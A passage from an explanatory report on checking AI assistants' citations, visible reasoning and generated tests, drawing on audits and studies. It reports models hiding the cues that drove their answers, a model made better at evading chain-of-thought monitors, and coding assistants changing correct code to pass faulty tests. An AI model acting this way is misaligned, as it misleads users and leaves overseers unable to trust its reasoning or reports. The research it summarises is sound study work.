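The fetching program retrieved 58.3% of the distinct addresses. Forums and blogs often blocked it, and it also had trouble with PDF files. Seo and colleagues call their failure rates lower bounds because many of the lost pages were of doubtful types. This argument holds only partly for suitability, because many of the lost PDFs were research papers and official documents. It does not hold for fidelity, because a forum page can contain exactly what an answer attributes to it. Of the 1,271,046 citations collected, 232,986 are known fidelity failures. The true failure rate would be 18% if all the ungraded citations were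 faithful and 58% if none were. Neither extreme is likely, but the ungraded pages leave the true rate uncertain.

Finally, the audit used the providers' developer interfaces, and users of the ordinary apps may see different sources. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, recorded ChatGPT's web searches and compared them with results from OpenAI's developer interface and from Google. Together, those results included only 26 to 28% of the web addresses ChatGPT cited. An audit through the developer interface is therefore good evidence that assistants often misattribute claims, but weaker evidence of how often a particular app does so today. Seo and colleagues themselves warn that the ranking of providers could reverse within a few months.

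### Dead links and invented references

Without search, a language model can produce a plausible title and address for a page that never existed. Search makes this less likely, because it gives the model real addresses to copy.

In CiteTrace, for eight of the ten models, between 2.1% and 5.0% of citations led to addresses the program could never reach. Most invented pages would fall into this group, so these models probably seldom invented pages, although a made-up address can occasionally lead to a live page. The group also includes real pages that have gone offline. For example, GPT-5 cited the US government's Fifth National Climate Assessment, whose website had been offline since June 2025.

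Google's two models had much higher rates, 14.4% and 15.5%, but the reason may be broken redirect links rather than invented ones. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini returns redirect links that work when a person clicks them but that a program cannot trace to the page behind them. If some of these links had stopped working before the CiteTrace program followed them, it would have recorded dead links to pages that still exist.

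Readers more often meet answers with no references at all, which made up 7.2% of answers in CiteTrace. One reason is that assistants differ in how readily they search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave the same 1,000 prompts to four models. GPT-5.3 searched the web on 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825.

### From one citation to a whole answer

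An answer usually has several citations, and the reader may depend on all of them. If each one fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* hold is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With CiteTrace's 30.6% and eight citations:

(1 − 0.306)⁸ = 0.694⁸ ≈ 0.054

So all eight citations would support their claims about 5% of the time. Even at Claude Haiku's 12.3% failure rate, the chance would be 35%. If a much better assistant had only 5% of its citations fail, a report with 50 citations would still be free of failures only about 8% of the time.

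Citation failures within an answer are probably not independent. Several links may lead to the same page, so one bad choice of page can make them all fail. An assistant that misreads the question may search for the wrong thing and cite several irrelevant pages. Good sources are also easy to find for some questions and scarce for others. These factors would concentrate failures in some answers and leave more answers with none than if failures were independent.

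The last two columns of the table are consistent with this. Every model produced more clean answers than the formula predicts from its average number of citations. For Gemini 3 Flash, the formula predicts 8%, but the observed share was 35%. However, the number of citations also varies from answer to answer, and that alone could produce such a gap. Suppose half of an assistant's answers had one citation and half had thirteen, and each citation had an independent 30% chance of failing. The short answers would be clean 70% of the time and the long ones about 1%, or 35% overall, although an answer with the average of seven citations would be clean only 8% of the time. The averages therefore can't show how strongly failures cluster, but they do show that the 5% forecast is too pessimistic for a typical answer.

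Seo and colleagues also count the answers with at least one failure of any kind, including unsuitable sources and mismatched purposes. The share ranges from 71.3% for Claude Haiku to 96.1% for the reasoning version of Grok. The abstract gives the upper end as "up to 96% of users", while the main text gives up to 90%. The results table supports the higher number, but it counts answers, and the study did not follow individual users. A person who reads ten answers a week will eventually see a flawed citation with any of these models.

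In medical answers too, single claims are fully supported more often than whole answers are. Wu and colleagues (2025) audited such answers in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*. According to Suzgun and colleagues, the audit found that 30 to 50% of individual statements may lack adequate support. Seo and colleagues cite it as finding that up to 90% of responses lack full support.

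### Whether the model used the page

Wallat and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, distinguish a correct citation from one the model relied on. A model may write an answer it learned in training, then cite a retrieved page that happens to agree. The citation is correct, but the page played no part in producing the answer. GopherCite was designed to write its answer first and add the citation afterwards.

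Answers can also contain claims that the model could have taken from pages it retrieved but did not cite. Amani and colleagues found such claims when they studied 171,264 conversations donated by 613 people, together with the search records behind them, and ran their own tests on four models. Assistants retrieve many more pages than they show. In the two ChatGPT settings that Jiang and colleagues studied most closely, each run retrieved an average of 19 to 23 main pages and cited about six. The selection also varied between runs. When Jiang and colleagues asked the same question 20 times, 41 to 45% of the candidate pages appeared in only one run.

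Two audits seem to conflict, perhaps because assistants often take a fact from one page, or from their training, and link to another. In their study of news questions, Suzgun and colleagues found that models which retrieve the right page almost always extract the right answer, but in CiteTrace, nearly a third of citations fail on fidelity. A question in CiteTrace about how much vitamin A is in a gram of fish oil is a likely example. All ten models concluded that standard supplements contain very little, but the share of citations that failed ranged from none for the two Claude models to all for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

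How an assistant found a cited page affects how much weight a reader should give it, though this may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether one claim is true. If the label gives 75 mg per kilogram, it does so however the model arrived at the figure. An assistant that reads before writing can learn from a page that its initial idea was wrong. If it writes first and then looks for a page that agrees, it will often find one, because the web contains pages supporting a great many false claims. A researcher can test whether the answer depends on the page by changing or removing the page and seeing whether the answer changes, but an ordinary user can't.

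### Accurate citations to the wrong page

News questions are a hard test because the events happened after the model's training, so the assistant has to find information about them. Over two weeks in February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from same-day BBC articles in six languages and gave them to six assistants. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6% right. This score somewhat overstates the assistants' ability, since accuracy across the group fell by 16 to 17 points in a smaller test without answer options.

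Assistants that cited more often were not clearly more accurate. GPT-5 gave at least one link in 97.8% of its responses and answered 85.0% of the questions correctly, while Gemini 3 Pro gave links in 84.7% and answered 93.7% correctly. A user who chose between these two by how often they gave links would have picked the less accurate one. However, six assistants are too few to rule out a connection between citation and accuracy.

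The study classified 1,497 errors. The assistant made 38.8% of them because it found nothing useful, and another 32.7% because it found a page on the right subject with different details and answered accurately from that page. For example, one question came from a BBC Hindi article that put Indian sailors at 7% of the world's merchant crews, but the assistant answered from English-language reports, which give 10 to 12%. Only 3.3% of the errors came from misreading the right page.

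A citation to the English report would pass a fidelity check, and its publisher might also count as suitable. The report may even be correct, since it could cover another year or define the workforce differently, but it still gives the wrong answer to a question about what the BBC article reported. The nurse faces the same problem when an accurate link leads to a page about tablets. To catch this, the reader has to compare the page with her question as well as with the answer. A program that checks only the answer against the page does not make that comparison.

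### When the cited page is machine-written

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) examined how many of the pages that assistants cite are AI-generated. They put 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through the ordinary user interfaces and collected the 26,266 different web addresses they cited. They could read the text of 72.9% of these pages. Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, classed about 16% of the readable pages as AI-generated. The share was 7.3% for ChatGPT, 9.4% for Perplexity, 14.7% for Gemini and 27.8% for Copilot.

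The overall figure is more likely too low than too high. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 texts by people and 200 that the researchers had generated with AI to test it, but it missed about 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as AI-written. If it misses the same share everywhere and never flags human writing, the true figure would be about 23%. Both assumptions are doubtful, because the researchers could not confirm that all 105 articles were AI-written, and Pangram may also flag human writing that an AI has polished. The researchers checked 200 of the flagged pages and found no statement that the publisher had used AI.

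Allaham and Diakopoulos point out that AI-generated text is not necessarily poor. Some of the flagged pages were on PubMed Central, the US government's archive of medical papers, so a page on a reputable site may still be AI-generated.

Suppose the nurse's assistant gives the daily maximum as 4,000 mg for every adult and cites a health website with the same claim. The model may really have used that page, and citation precision and recall are both 100%, but the answer is wrong for her patient. If a careless person wrote the page, the mistake is independent of the assistant, and a second source will probably expose it. If a language model wrote the page, the mistake may come from the same gap in training that would have misled the assistant anyway. Several such websites could then repeat the error, and an assistant that cites three of them would seem to offer three independent sources when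 it has, in effect, only one.

Machine authorship matters more for that reason than for its effect on average quality. A machine-written summary that links to the drug label can still be useful because the nurse can check the label, while a human-written page that gives no source for its figure leaves her with nobody to ask. Either way, she needs to find out where the figure came from, and the closer a citation takes her to the people who measured or decided it, the fewer chances there were for errors. Here the regulator's label settles the approved limit, but many claims about medicine or history have no such document, so even a page that reports them faithfully may repeat a mistake.

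### What a working citation gives the reader

Citations have a great advantage over anything the assistant writes about its own answer because they can lead to evidence from outside the assistant. The reader also sees the surrounding text, including any exceptions the answer left out, and can show the page to a colleague who has never used the assistant.

In the study by Allaham and Diakopoulos, government sites received a third of the citations to the 25 websites that the assistants cited most. But those 25 websites accounted for less than a quarter of all citations, and 59% of the websites in the study appeared only once. A reader who follows the links will therefore often arrive at a publisher she has never heard of.

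Searching the web does not always make an answer more accurate. Amani and colleagues took the prompts for which each model had chosen to search and ran them again with search switched off. A language model scored the factual accuracy of both sets of answers on a scale up to 5. With search, GPT-5.3's score rose from 2.81 to 3.50, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 3.41 to 3.29. The value of a citation therefore depends largely on whether a person or an automatic checker opens it.

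When the claim is on the cited page, a search for the number or a distinctive word often finds it in seconds. If the search finds nothing, the reader may have to read the whole page to be sure the claim is missing, because the author may have worded it differently. Readers who check will face this slower task often, since the claim was entirely missing in 24.5% of CiteTrace's citations. An exact quotation beside the link, of the kind GopherCite gave, removes most of this work. The reader searches for the quoted words, and if they are not on the page, the citation has failed. Otherwise, she can read the sentences around them to see whether they apply to a patient who weighs 44 kg.

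## Visible reasoning: whether the displayed steps are the ones that produced the answer

Visible reasoning comes from the model itself, unlike a cited page. A reader can check whether the steps hold up as an argument. She can also read them as a record of how the model arrived at its answer, such as whether it used the drug label or just agreed with a guess in her question. This second use depends on *faithfulness*, which is whether the steps reflect what actually led the model to its answer.

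### What users see in late 2026

Users of ChatGPT and Claude see a summary of the reasoning or nothing. OpenAI has shown summaries instead of the raw chain of thought since o1. Its guide *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* confirms that the models OpenAI hosts do not offer the raw chain. People who run the gpt-oss models, which anyone can download, can read the raw chain, but the guide advises developers not to show it to end users.

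Anthropic is at least as strict. According to *Thinking*, part of its developer documentation, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Developers can receive either a summary written by a different model or an empty field. The empty field is the default for Claude 5 and later models, so an app built on these models shows no reasoning unless its developer requests the summary. For Claude 4 models, *Using extended thinking* describes a "Thinking" section that users of Anthropic's own app can open above the answer to read a summary. The summary sometimes breaks off with a notice that the rest is unavailable, because safety systems flagged something in the reasoning.

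According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while Claude 4 models return a summary. However, the Claude 4 system card, as quoted in a comment in the forum thread *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, said that only around 5% of reasoning chains were long enough to be summarised and that users saw the rest in full. DeepSeek-R1 is one of the few models that show their full reasoning, which is why Felder, Miller and colleagues, in *RETRACE* (2025), chose it for an experiment on readers.

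A summary may leave out something that was in the chain, and the chain itself may have left out something that influenced the answer. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but outsiders can't verify this because they receive the full chain only in encrypted form. Most of the experiments below examined raw chains, and users have no reason to expect a summary to be more faithful than the chain behind it.

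### Valid, faithful and legible

Steps are *valid* if each one follows from the stated facts and the steps before it. They are *legible* if a reader can tell what each step claims and which earlier steps it depends on. Neither property guarantees the other, and neither guarantees that the steps are *faithful*, meaning that they are the ones that produced the answer.

Suppose the nurse adds to her question that she thinks the maximum for her 44 kg patient is 3,300 mg. The assistant adopts her figure and then writes that the limit below 50 kg is 75 mg per kilogram, and that 75 × 44 = 3,300. The steps are valid and legible but not faithful, because her guess produced the answer. If she had suggested 2,640 mg, the assistant might have justified that figure just as well with four doses of 15 mg per kilogram.

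In another case the model does multiply 75 by 44, but makes a mistake and answers 3,200 mg. If the display shows the mistake, it is faithful and legible but not valid. A faithful and valid chain can also be almost unreadable. Felder and colleagues cite a measurement in which one small DeepSeek model averaged more than 15,000 tokens per mathematical question. Chains of that length are full of restarts, abandoned attempts and repeated checks.

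A reader who can check every step and starting fact doesn't need faithfulness, just as a proof checker doesn't need to know how the prover found the proof. Faithfulness matters to readers who can't check everything and who take the reasoning as a sign that the model considered the question properly, including anyone who skims a long display.

### The hint experiment

Researchers usually don't know what led a model to an answer. In a hint experiment they supply an influence of their own and then look for it in the chain:

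1. They put a set of multiple-choice questions to the model and record its answers.
2. They ask the same questions again with a cue that points to a different option, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switched to the option in the cue.
4. They read the chains for those cases and count how many mention the cue.

The faithfulness rate is the share of switches whose chain mentions the cue. Some switches happen by chance, and researchers can estimate how many. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each. With the cue, it switches to the suggested option on 400 questions and to one of the two remaining options on 60. The cue can't explain those 60, which average 30 per option, so about 30 of the 400 switches were probably chance too. If 100 chains mention the cue, the rate is 25% of the 400 switches, or 27% of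 the 370 that the cue probably caused.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this test on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In some prompts the user suggested an answer, and in others the correct answer to every worked example was option A. Across 13 kinds of task, such cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. Of the 426 explanations they read that supported an answer in line with the cue, only one mentioned the cue. The rest gave other reasons for the wrong answer.

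Those models had no special training in reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested two models that did, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek-R1 39%. These rates are far higher than one in 426, though the tasks and cues differ too much for a direct comparison. In *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) compared the two types of model on the same cues. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), a newer study of the same question, they found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than models without such training, but the only hints they used were users' opinions, on a single set of exam questions.

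These rates describe models that their developers have since replaced, so they shouldn't be applied to the assistants of late 2026. *Lie to Me* also reviews research suggesting that a single rate can't describe a model, since faithfulness varies with the task and the structure of the reasoning chain. Other researchers have tested faithfulness by cutting chains short, inserting mistakes into them or rewording them. If inserting a mistake doesn't change the answer, the model probably wasn't relying on that step.

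The hint experiment can detect one important kind of omission, but it can't show that a chain of reasoning is faithful. The chain might include the professor's opinion and still omit other influences on the answer. If it omits the hint, some of the chain may still be true.

### When a model needs its written steps

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, objected in August 2025 that the usual hints are too easy to use. Its report, *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, describes experiments with hints that models could use only by working something out. The models' chains of thought nearly always showed that work.

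*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why this should happen. A standard language model passes its text through a fixed number of layers for each new token. It can act on "the professor thinks C" within those layers, but a calculation with many dependent steps needs more than they allow, so the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. On hard tasks, the chain therefore contains information the model needs, and someone reading it may learn what the model is doing even if it leaves out some influences.

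The argument is weakest for short questions. A model can easily do one multiplication without writing anything down, so it may not have used the steps shown beside the answer of 3,300 mg. But it could hardly produce a dosing schedule for forty patients without writing out intermediate results, and a mistake in those results would probably carry over into the schedule.

Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity fragile because training that rewards pleasant-looking chains could make the text a less accurate record of the model's computation, and a different design could let a model do more of its computation without writing it down. OpenAI's current flagship, GPT-6 Astra, may already have such a design. Fortune (2026) reports that it uses looped Transformers, which pass the text through the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. The safety experts in the article worried that other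 companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read the steps, but they did not claim that it necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard.

*Monitorability* is how well a person or program can detect a model's misconduct from its chain. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that it is lower in Astra than in the company's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better able to control what it writes in its chain and less likely to include incriminating information. Gizmodo quotes the model's safety card, which describes the decrease as "substantial". The findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, so they show what it can do under instruction but are weak evidence of how often it misleads anyone in ordinary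 use. In the company's other tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol.

OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought. Ordinary users see at most a summary of the chain, so they have less information than OpenAI's monitors, which use the chain itself. The tests also don't support the assumption that chains become more revealing as models improve.

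### Can readers tell which steps mattered?

A chain can be necessary to the model and still mislead a reader about which parts were necessary. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can identify the earlier sentence on which a later one depends. They took chains that DeepSeek-R1 and another open model, Qwen-3, had written for 15 school mathematics problems. For each sentence they deleted one earlier sentence at a time, kept the rest, and had the model write the sentence again. With *q* for the question, *M* for the sentence the model writes next, and *s*₁ to *s*ₜ₋₁ for the sentences so far, the definition is:

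*s*ₜ depends on *s*꜀ if and only if *M*(*q*, *s*₁ … *s*ₜ₋₁) and *M*(*q*, *s*₁ … *s*ₜ₋₁ without *s*꜀) differ in meaning.

The model always output its most probable next token, so any difference came from the deletion, not chance. Levy and colleagues used a second model to judge whether the meaning had changed, and kept only the clear cases.

Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions each. They saw the chain up to a target sentence and chose which of four earlier sentences the target depended on. They also saw how the target would begin without the crucial sentence. On average they chose correctly 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant scored 48%. Familiarity with AI reasoning made no difference, nor did a scientific education or more time spent on a question. On half of the questions, at least 50% of the participants chose the same sentence,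 but that choice was right only about 40% of the time.

In one of the test's problems, James runs three sprints of 60 metres three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." A reader might well pick the earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint, but the question also gives that length, so deleting the sentence removed no information. The right choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without it the model would have begun its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find". The test therefore partly measures what steers the model towards its next sentence, which can differ from what supports the answer.

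Deleting one sentence at a time also misses duplicates. If two sentences give the same fact, deleting either one has no effect, even though the model needs one of them. The problems were also easy enough for both models to solve every one, so the chain may have mattered less than it would on a hard task. The average combines very different scores for the two models, with participants scoring 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's chains and 20.9%, below guessing, on Qwen-3's. The experiment shows that people are bad at predicting the effect of a deletion, but not that they misunderstand the mathematics.

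Researchers who used other measurements also found a mismatch. *Thought Anchors* (2025) includes a method that blocks the model from drawing on one earlier sentence and measures how far the probabilities of a later sentence shift. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) compares such scores with the links that the text suggests, such as a conclusion following from a premise, in an open model's solutions to competition mathematics. The two agreed little, and mainly because sentences close together tended to be linked on both measures. But *ReasoningFlow* points to evidence that distance alone makes such measurements noisy, so the measurement method may account for some of the mismatch.

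*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) examines which steps influenced the answer and whether the text reveals them. The important steps could be identified from the text reasonably well in incorrect responses, but hardly at all in correct ones. A reader who finds a mistake may therefore have found a step that influenced the answer, while a reader of a correct solution has little idea which steps did.

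### Do readers notice mistakes?

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice flaws in a model's reasoning, not whether the reasoning was faithful. Each of 800 participants saw one image with a short description of a social situation, a model's verdict on whether the conduct was acceptable, and a chain of reasoning for that verdict. Some chains had no known errors. In the rest, the researchers removed an important step, added a contradiction, or invented a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

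| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No known error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

A reader can catch a contradiction by comparing two sentences, or an invented detail by checking it against the picture, but a missing step leaves no text to check. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may also have thought the missing step too obvious to mention, so some misses may not have been failures of attention. Still, the weakness matters because missing steps were also the most common error in the reasoning that six models produced on their own. The display that arrived at 2,640 mg had the same flaw, since it left out the label's daily maximum.

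People who reported an error in flawed reasoning gave the system an average trust rating of 1.99. Those who missed the error gave 3.12, close to the 3.23 for reasoning without errors. This result is weaker than Park and colleagues' phrase "blind trust" might suggest, because average trust was below the midpoint of the scale in every group, even the one shown reasoning without errors. The figures also can't show that agreeing with a verdict makes people careless, since someone who spots an error has a good reason to disagree.

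Readers reported fewer errors when the wording was confident (40.5%) than when it was neutral (47.0%) or hedged (50.4%). Their agreement and trust hardly changed. The averages appear to include the error-free chains, so part of the drop could be fewer false alarms, although Park and colleagues saw the largest effect on missing steps. In everyday use people probably catch fewer errors than in this experiment, because nobody asks them to look for one. But readers might do better with a calculation than with moral judgments, which have no agreed answer to check against.

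A user who has another model check for missing steps must then decide whether to trust that model. In tests by Park and colleagues, six models caught 30 to 68% of missing steps. With a prompt that asked specifically about missing steps, detection rose to 90%, but the checker also wrongly flagged half of the chains that had none.

Better presentation helps people understand a long chain of reasoning, but there is little evidence that it helps them judge the answer. Felder and colleagues built ReTrace, a program in which a second model sorts the chain into phases such as defining the problem, finding a first solution and checking it. Users can open each phase to read a short summary and the original text. Eighteen people each worked through three problems, one with plain text and one with each of two ReTrace layouts. Their summaries of the model's strategy had a median score of 1.5 out of 2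 with ReTrace and 1.0 with plain text. One layout also significantly reduced the effort they reported.

Participants were no better at deciding whether the final answer was correct with either of the two layouts than with plain text. Seventeen of 18 judged it correctly with plain text, and 17 and 16 did so with the two layouts. The problems were easy and left almost no room for improvement, so harder ones might still show a benefit. Participants were surprised by how much of the text was rechecking, which made up 88% of the steps in one chain. Some said the repeated checks made them doubt the answer, while most said that understanding the process better made them more confident. Felder and colleagues do not claim that the chain reflects the model's internal process. The added confidence may therefore come from understanding a text that only partly explains the answer.

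### What a reader can infer from the steps

The figures from Park and colleagues allow a rough estimate of what it is worth to read a chain and find nothing wrong. Suppose half of all chains have a missing step and half have no error. Readers report nothing in 84.5% of the error-free chains and in 60.6% of those with a missing step. The chance that a chain is free of errors, given that a reader has found none, is then:

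84.5 ÷ (84.5 + 60.6) ≈ 58%

If half of the reasoning chains are flawed and a reader finds no error in one, the probability that it is sound rises from 50% to only 58% when the possible flaw is a missing step, and to 73% when it is a contradiction. If the reader reports an error, the probability that the chain is flawed rises from 50% to 72% for a missing step and 82% for a contradiction. Experts checking arithmetic would do better than these participants, and real chains are not split evenly between sound and flawed. But whenever readers miss many errors and raise few false alarms, a reported error is stronger evidence than a report of no error.

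Reasoning with no faulty steps can still lead to a wrong answer if it starts from a false premise. A faulty step is a reason to check the answer by other means, but it doesn't prove the answer wrong. The model may have corrected the mistake later, the summary of its reasoning may have introduced it, or the answer may never have depended on that step.

The steps can also help a reader decide what to check, whether or not they are faithful. With only the answer, 2,640 mg, the nurse has just that figure to look up. If the steps include 15 mg per kilogram every six hours, she can search the label for that schedule and find the separate daily maximum next to it.

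She can also run a crude hint experiment on her own question. If she suggested a figure, she can ask again in a new conversation without suggesting it. One changed answer proves little because answers vary by chance, but if the assistant repeatedly gives her figure when she suggests it and a different one when she doesn't, the suggestion probably produced the answer.

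## Runnable tests: what a passing test suite shows

Readers have to judge each step of an assistant's visible reasoning, but a code test either passes or fails. If a test checks that the dose function returns 3,300 for an input of 44, the result doesn't depend on how convincing the assistant's explanation sounds. Each run covers only one input, though, and somebody still has to know what the output should be.

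### Kinds of tests and measures of their quality

A *unit test* runs one small piece of code, such as a single function, on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected value. For example, a unit test could check that the dose function returns 3,300 mg for a 44 kg patient. A *property-based test* checks a rule that should hold for many inputs, which a program generates, often hundreds at random. For the dose function, two suitable rules are that the maximum never exceeds 4,000 mg and that a heavier patient never has a lower maximum. With such rules, the tester doesn't have to calculate every answer, but the tests miss more mistakes. For example, a function that returned 2,000 mg for everyone would satisfy both rules.

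*Coverage* is the share of the code's lines that the tests run. Tests at 44 kg and 70 kg give the dose function full coverage, because the first runs the rule for lighter patients and the second runs the rule for heavier ones. They would still miss the typing mistake described earlier, "greater than" instead of "greater than or equal to", which affects only a patient of exactly 50 kg.

*Mutation testing* can find gaps like this. A program makes small deliberate mistakes in the code, one at a time, and runs the tests on each altered version. If every test still passes, the suite cannot detect that mistake. Changing the comparison in the dose function would show that the suite needs a test at 50 kg.

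Coverage and mutation scores both measure tests against the existing code, even if that code is wrong. If the assistant had written 4,500 instead of 4,000, and its tests expected 4,500, the suite could still score perfectly on both. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review of research on tests written by language models, describes a replication study in which these scores helped to compare models when the code was probably correct, but were less reliable guides to whether tests would find bugs already in it.

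### How one knows the expected output

In software engineering, a *test oracle* is whatever determines the correct output for a test (the term is unrelated to oracle AI). It may be a person with the drug label, a written specification, an older version of the program, or an independently written second program. The *test oracle problem* is that many programs have no oracle that is both reliable and easy to use. The nurse can multiply 75 by 44, but nobody can work out by hand what a weather simulation should predict.

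Many tools avoid the problem by running the code and recording its current output as the expected value. These *regression tests* can reveal that a later change altered the program's behaviour, but not that the code was already wrong when the tool recorded the output.

### What a pass shows

Suppose a fault makes the code give a wrong result on a fraction *p* of inputs. A test on one randomly chosen input misses the fault with probability 1 − *p*. If *n* tests choose their inputs independently, and the oracle is always right, the chance that all of them miss it is:

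(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The mistyped comparison makes a convenient example. Suppose the ward's scales report weights in steps of 0.1 kg, and the tests draw at random from the 1,000 weights between 30.0 and 129.9 kg. Only 50.0 kg gives a wrong result, so *p* is 0.001. One hundred tests miss the fault with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905, or about 90% of the time. For a 95% chance of catching it, the tester needs:

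0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

That is about 3,000 tests. For any small *p*, the number is roughly 3 ÷ *p*, so a fault ten times rarer takes ten times as many tests.

If 3,000 random tests pass, the tester has good evidence that the code fails on fewer than about one in 1,000 inputs drawn the same way. The code may still have a rarer fault. A program that fails on one input in 10,000 would fail about 100 times a day if it handled a million requests a day.

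Someone who reads the label needs only one test, at 50 kg, because programmers often make mistakes where one rule ends and another begins. A well-chosen test can be worth thousands of random ones. The formula also assumes that the tests use the same mix of inputs as real use. If a ward rounds weights to whole kilograms, patients recorded at exactly 50 kg will appear far more often than once in 1,000.

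### When one model writes both the code and the tests

An assistant that writes both the code and its tests breaks the formula's assumptions. It may choose inputs it already thought of while writing the code, and its expected values may contain the same mistake as the code. Let *s* be the chance that all the tests share the code's misunderstanding, in which case they all pass. Even if the tests are otherwise as good as random ones, the chance of missing the fault is:

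*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Adding tests shrinks the second term but leaves *s* unchanged. If *s* is 30%, even a million tests miss the fault at least 30% of the time.

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how writing code first affects the tests a model writes. Five models each wrote solutions to short Python tasks. The researchers kept faulty solutions that were hard to catch, excluding any that failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests, and then asked the same model to write tests. A test suite caught a fault if at least one of its tests failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. The models' tests caught 25% of the faults when written in a new conversation from the task description alone, compared with 14% when written in the same conversation as the faulty code.

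Coverage didn't reveal this difference, because every model's tests ran between about 95% and 99% of the lines on average in both settings. Writing more tests didn't help either. One prompting method raised Claude Haiku 4.5's total from 4,374 tests to 7,789, but these tests, written with the code in view, caught fewer faults than the smaller set written from the description alone.

The expected values are the most likely cause. Tests written from the description alone caught more faults than other tests, even though they often triggered the faulty behaviour less frequently. This suggests that tests written after the code often used an input that triggered the fault but had the wrong expected answer. Konstantinou and colleagues did not check the expected values directly.

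Other research has similar findings. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) gives an example of a model that mistook a faulty comparison of two pieces of text for the intended behaviour and wrote a test that required it. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), the models that wrote the most effective tests from correct code were also the most easily misled by buggy code, with a correlation of 0.90. Perhaps a model that is good at reading what code does is also good at writing tests that confirm that behaviour, even when it is wrong.

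A user can reduce the problem, but not remove it, by asking for tests in a new conversation, from the description, before showing the assistant any code. Tests written this way still missed three quarters of the hard faults. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found a similar limit when models received inputs known to trigger the faults and an explicit description of the intended behaviour. Their corrected test suites caught at most about 30% of faults. Someone other than the model therefore has to confirm the expected values.

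### Tests that reject correct code

A test suite can reject correct code as well as accept faulty code. Most evidence on both errors comes from SWE-bench, a set of tasks for comparing coding models. Each task takes a real problem report from an open-source Python project. The model receives the report and the existing code and produces a *patch*, a set of changes that should solve the problem. A program then runs tests that the model was not given. The project's developers added some of these tests with their original fix. Those tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is solved. The others already pass on the old code and check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. SWE-bench Verified is a selection of 500 tasks that software engineers reviewed for fairness.

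OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these tasks, which the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct solution doesn't need. One suite imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem report, so a correct patch with another name failed.
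- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the report didn't mention. In one case the developers had fixed three problems at once, and the task described only one of them.
- The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit tasks that a strong model kept failing and did not check the rest. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, which is 16% of the benchmark's 500.

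OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that too. Its audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated them and a researcher made the final judgment, confirming 200, while a separate group of engineers confirmed 249. OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation. The 30% covers both kinds of error, because it includes tests so weak that an incomplete patch can pass. The engineers chose weak tests as the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, counts only tasks that are unsolvable because they are ambiguous or have overly narrow tests, and puts them at 15 to 24%.

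Tests that reject correct code matter to ordinary users because coding assistants keep revising their work until the tests pass. The assistant may replace the correct code with code that satisfies the faulty test. A failed test is therefore a reason to check both the code and the test.

### Tests that accept wrong code

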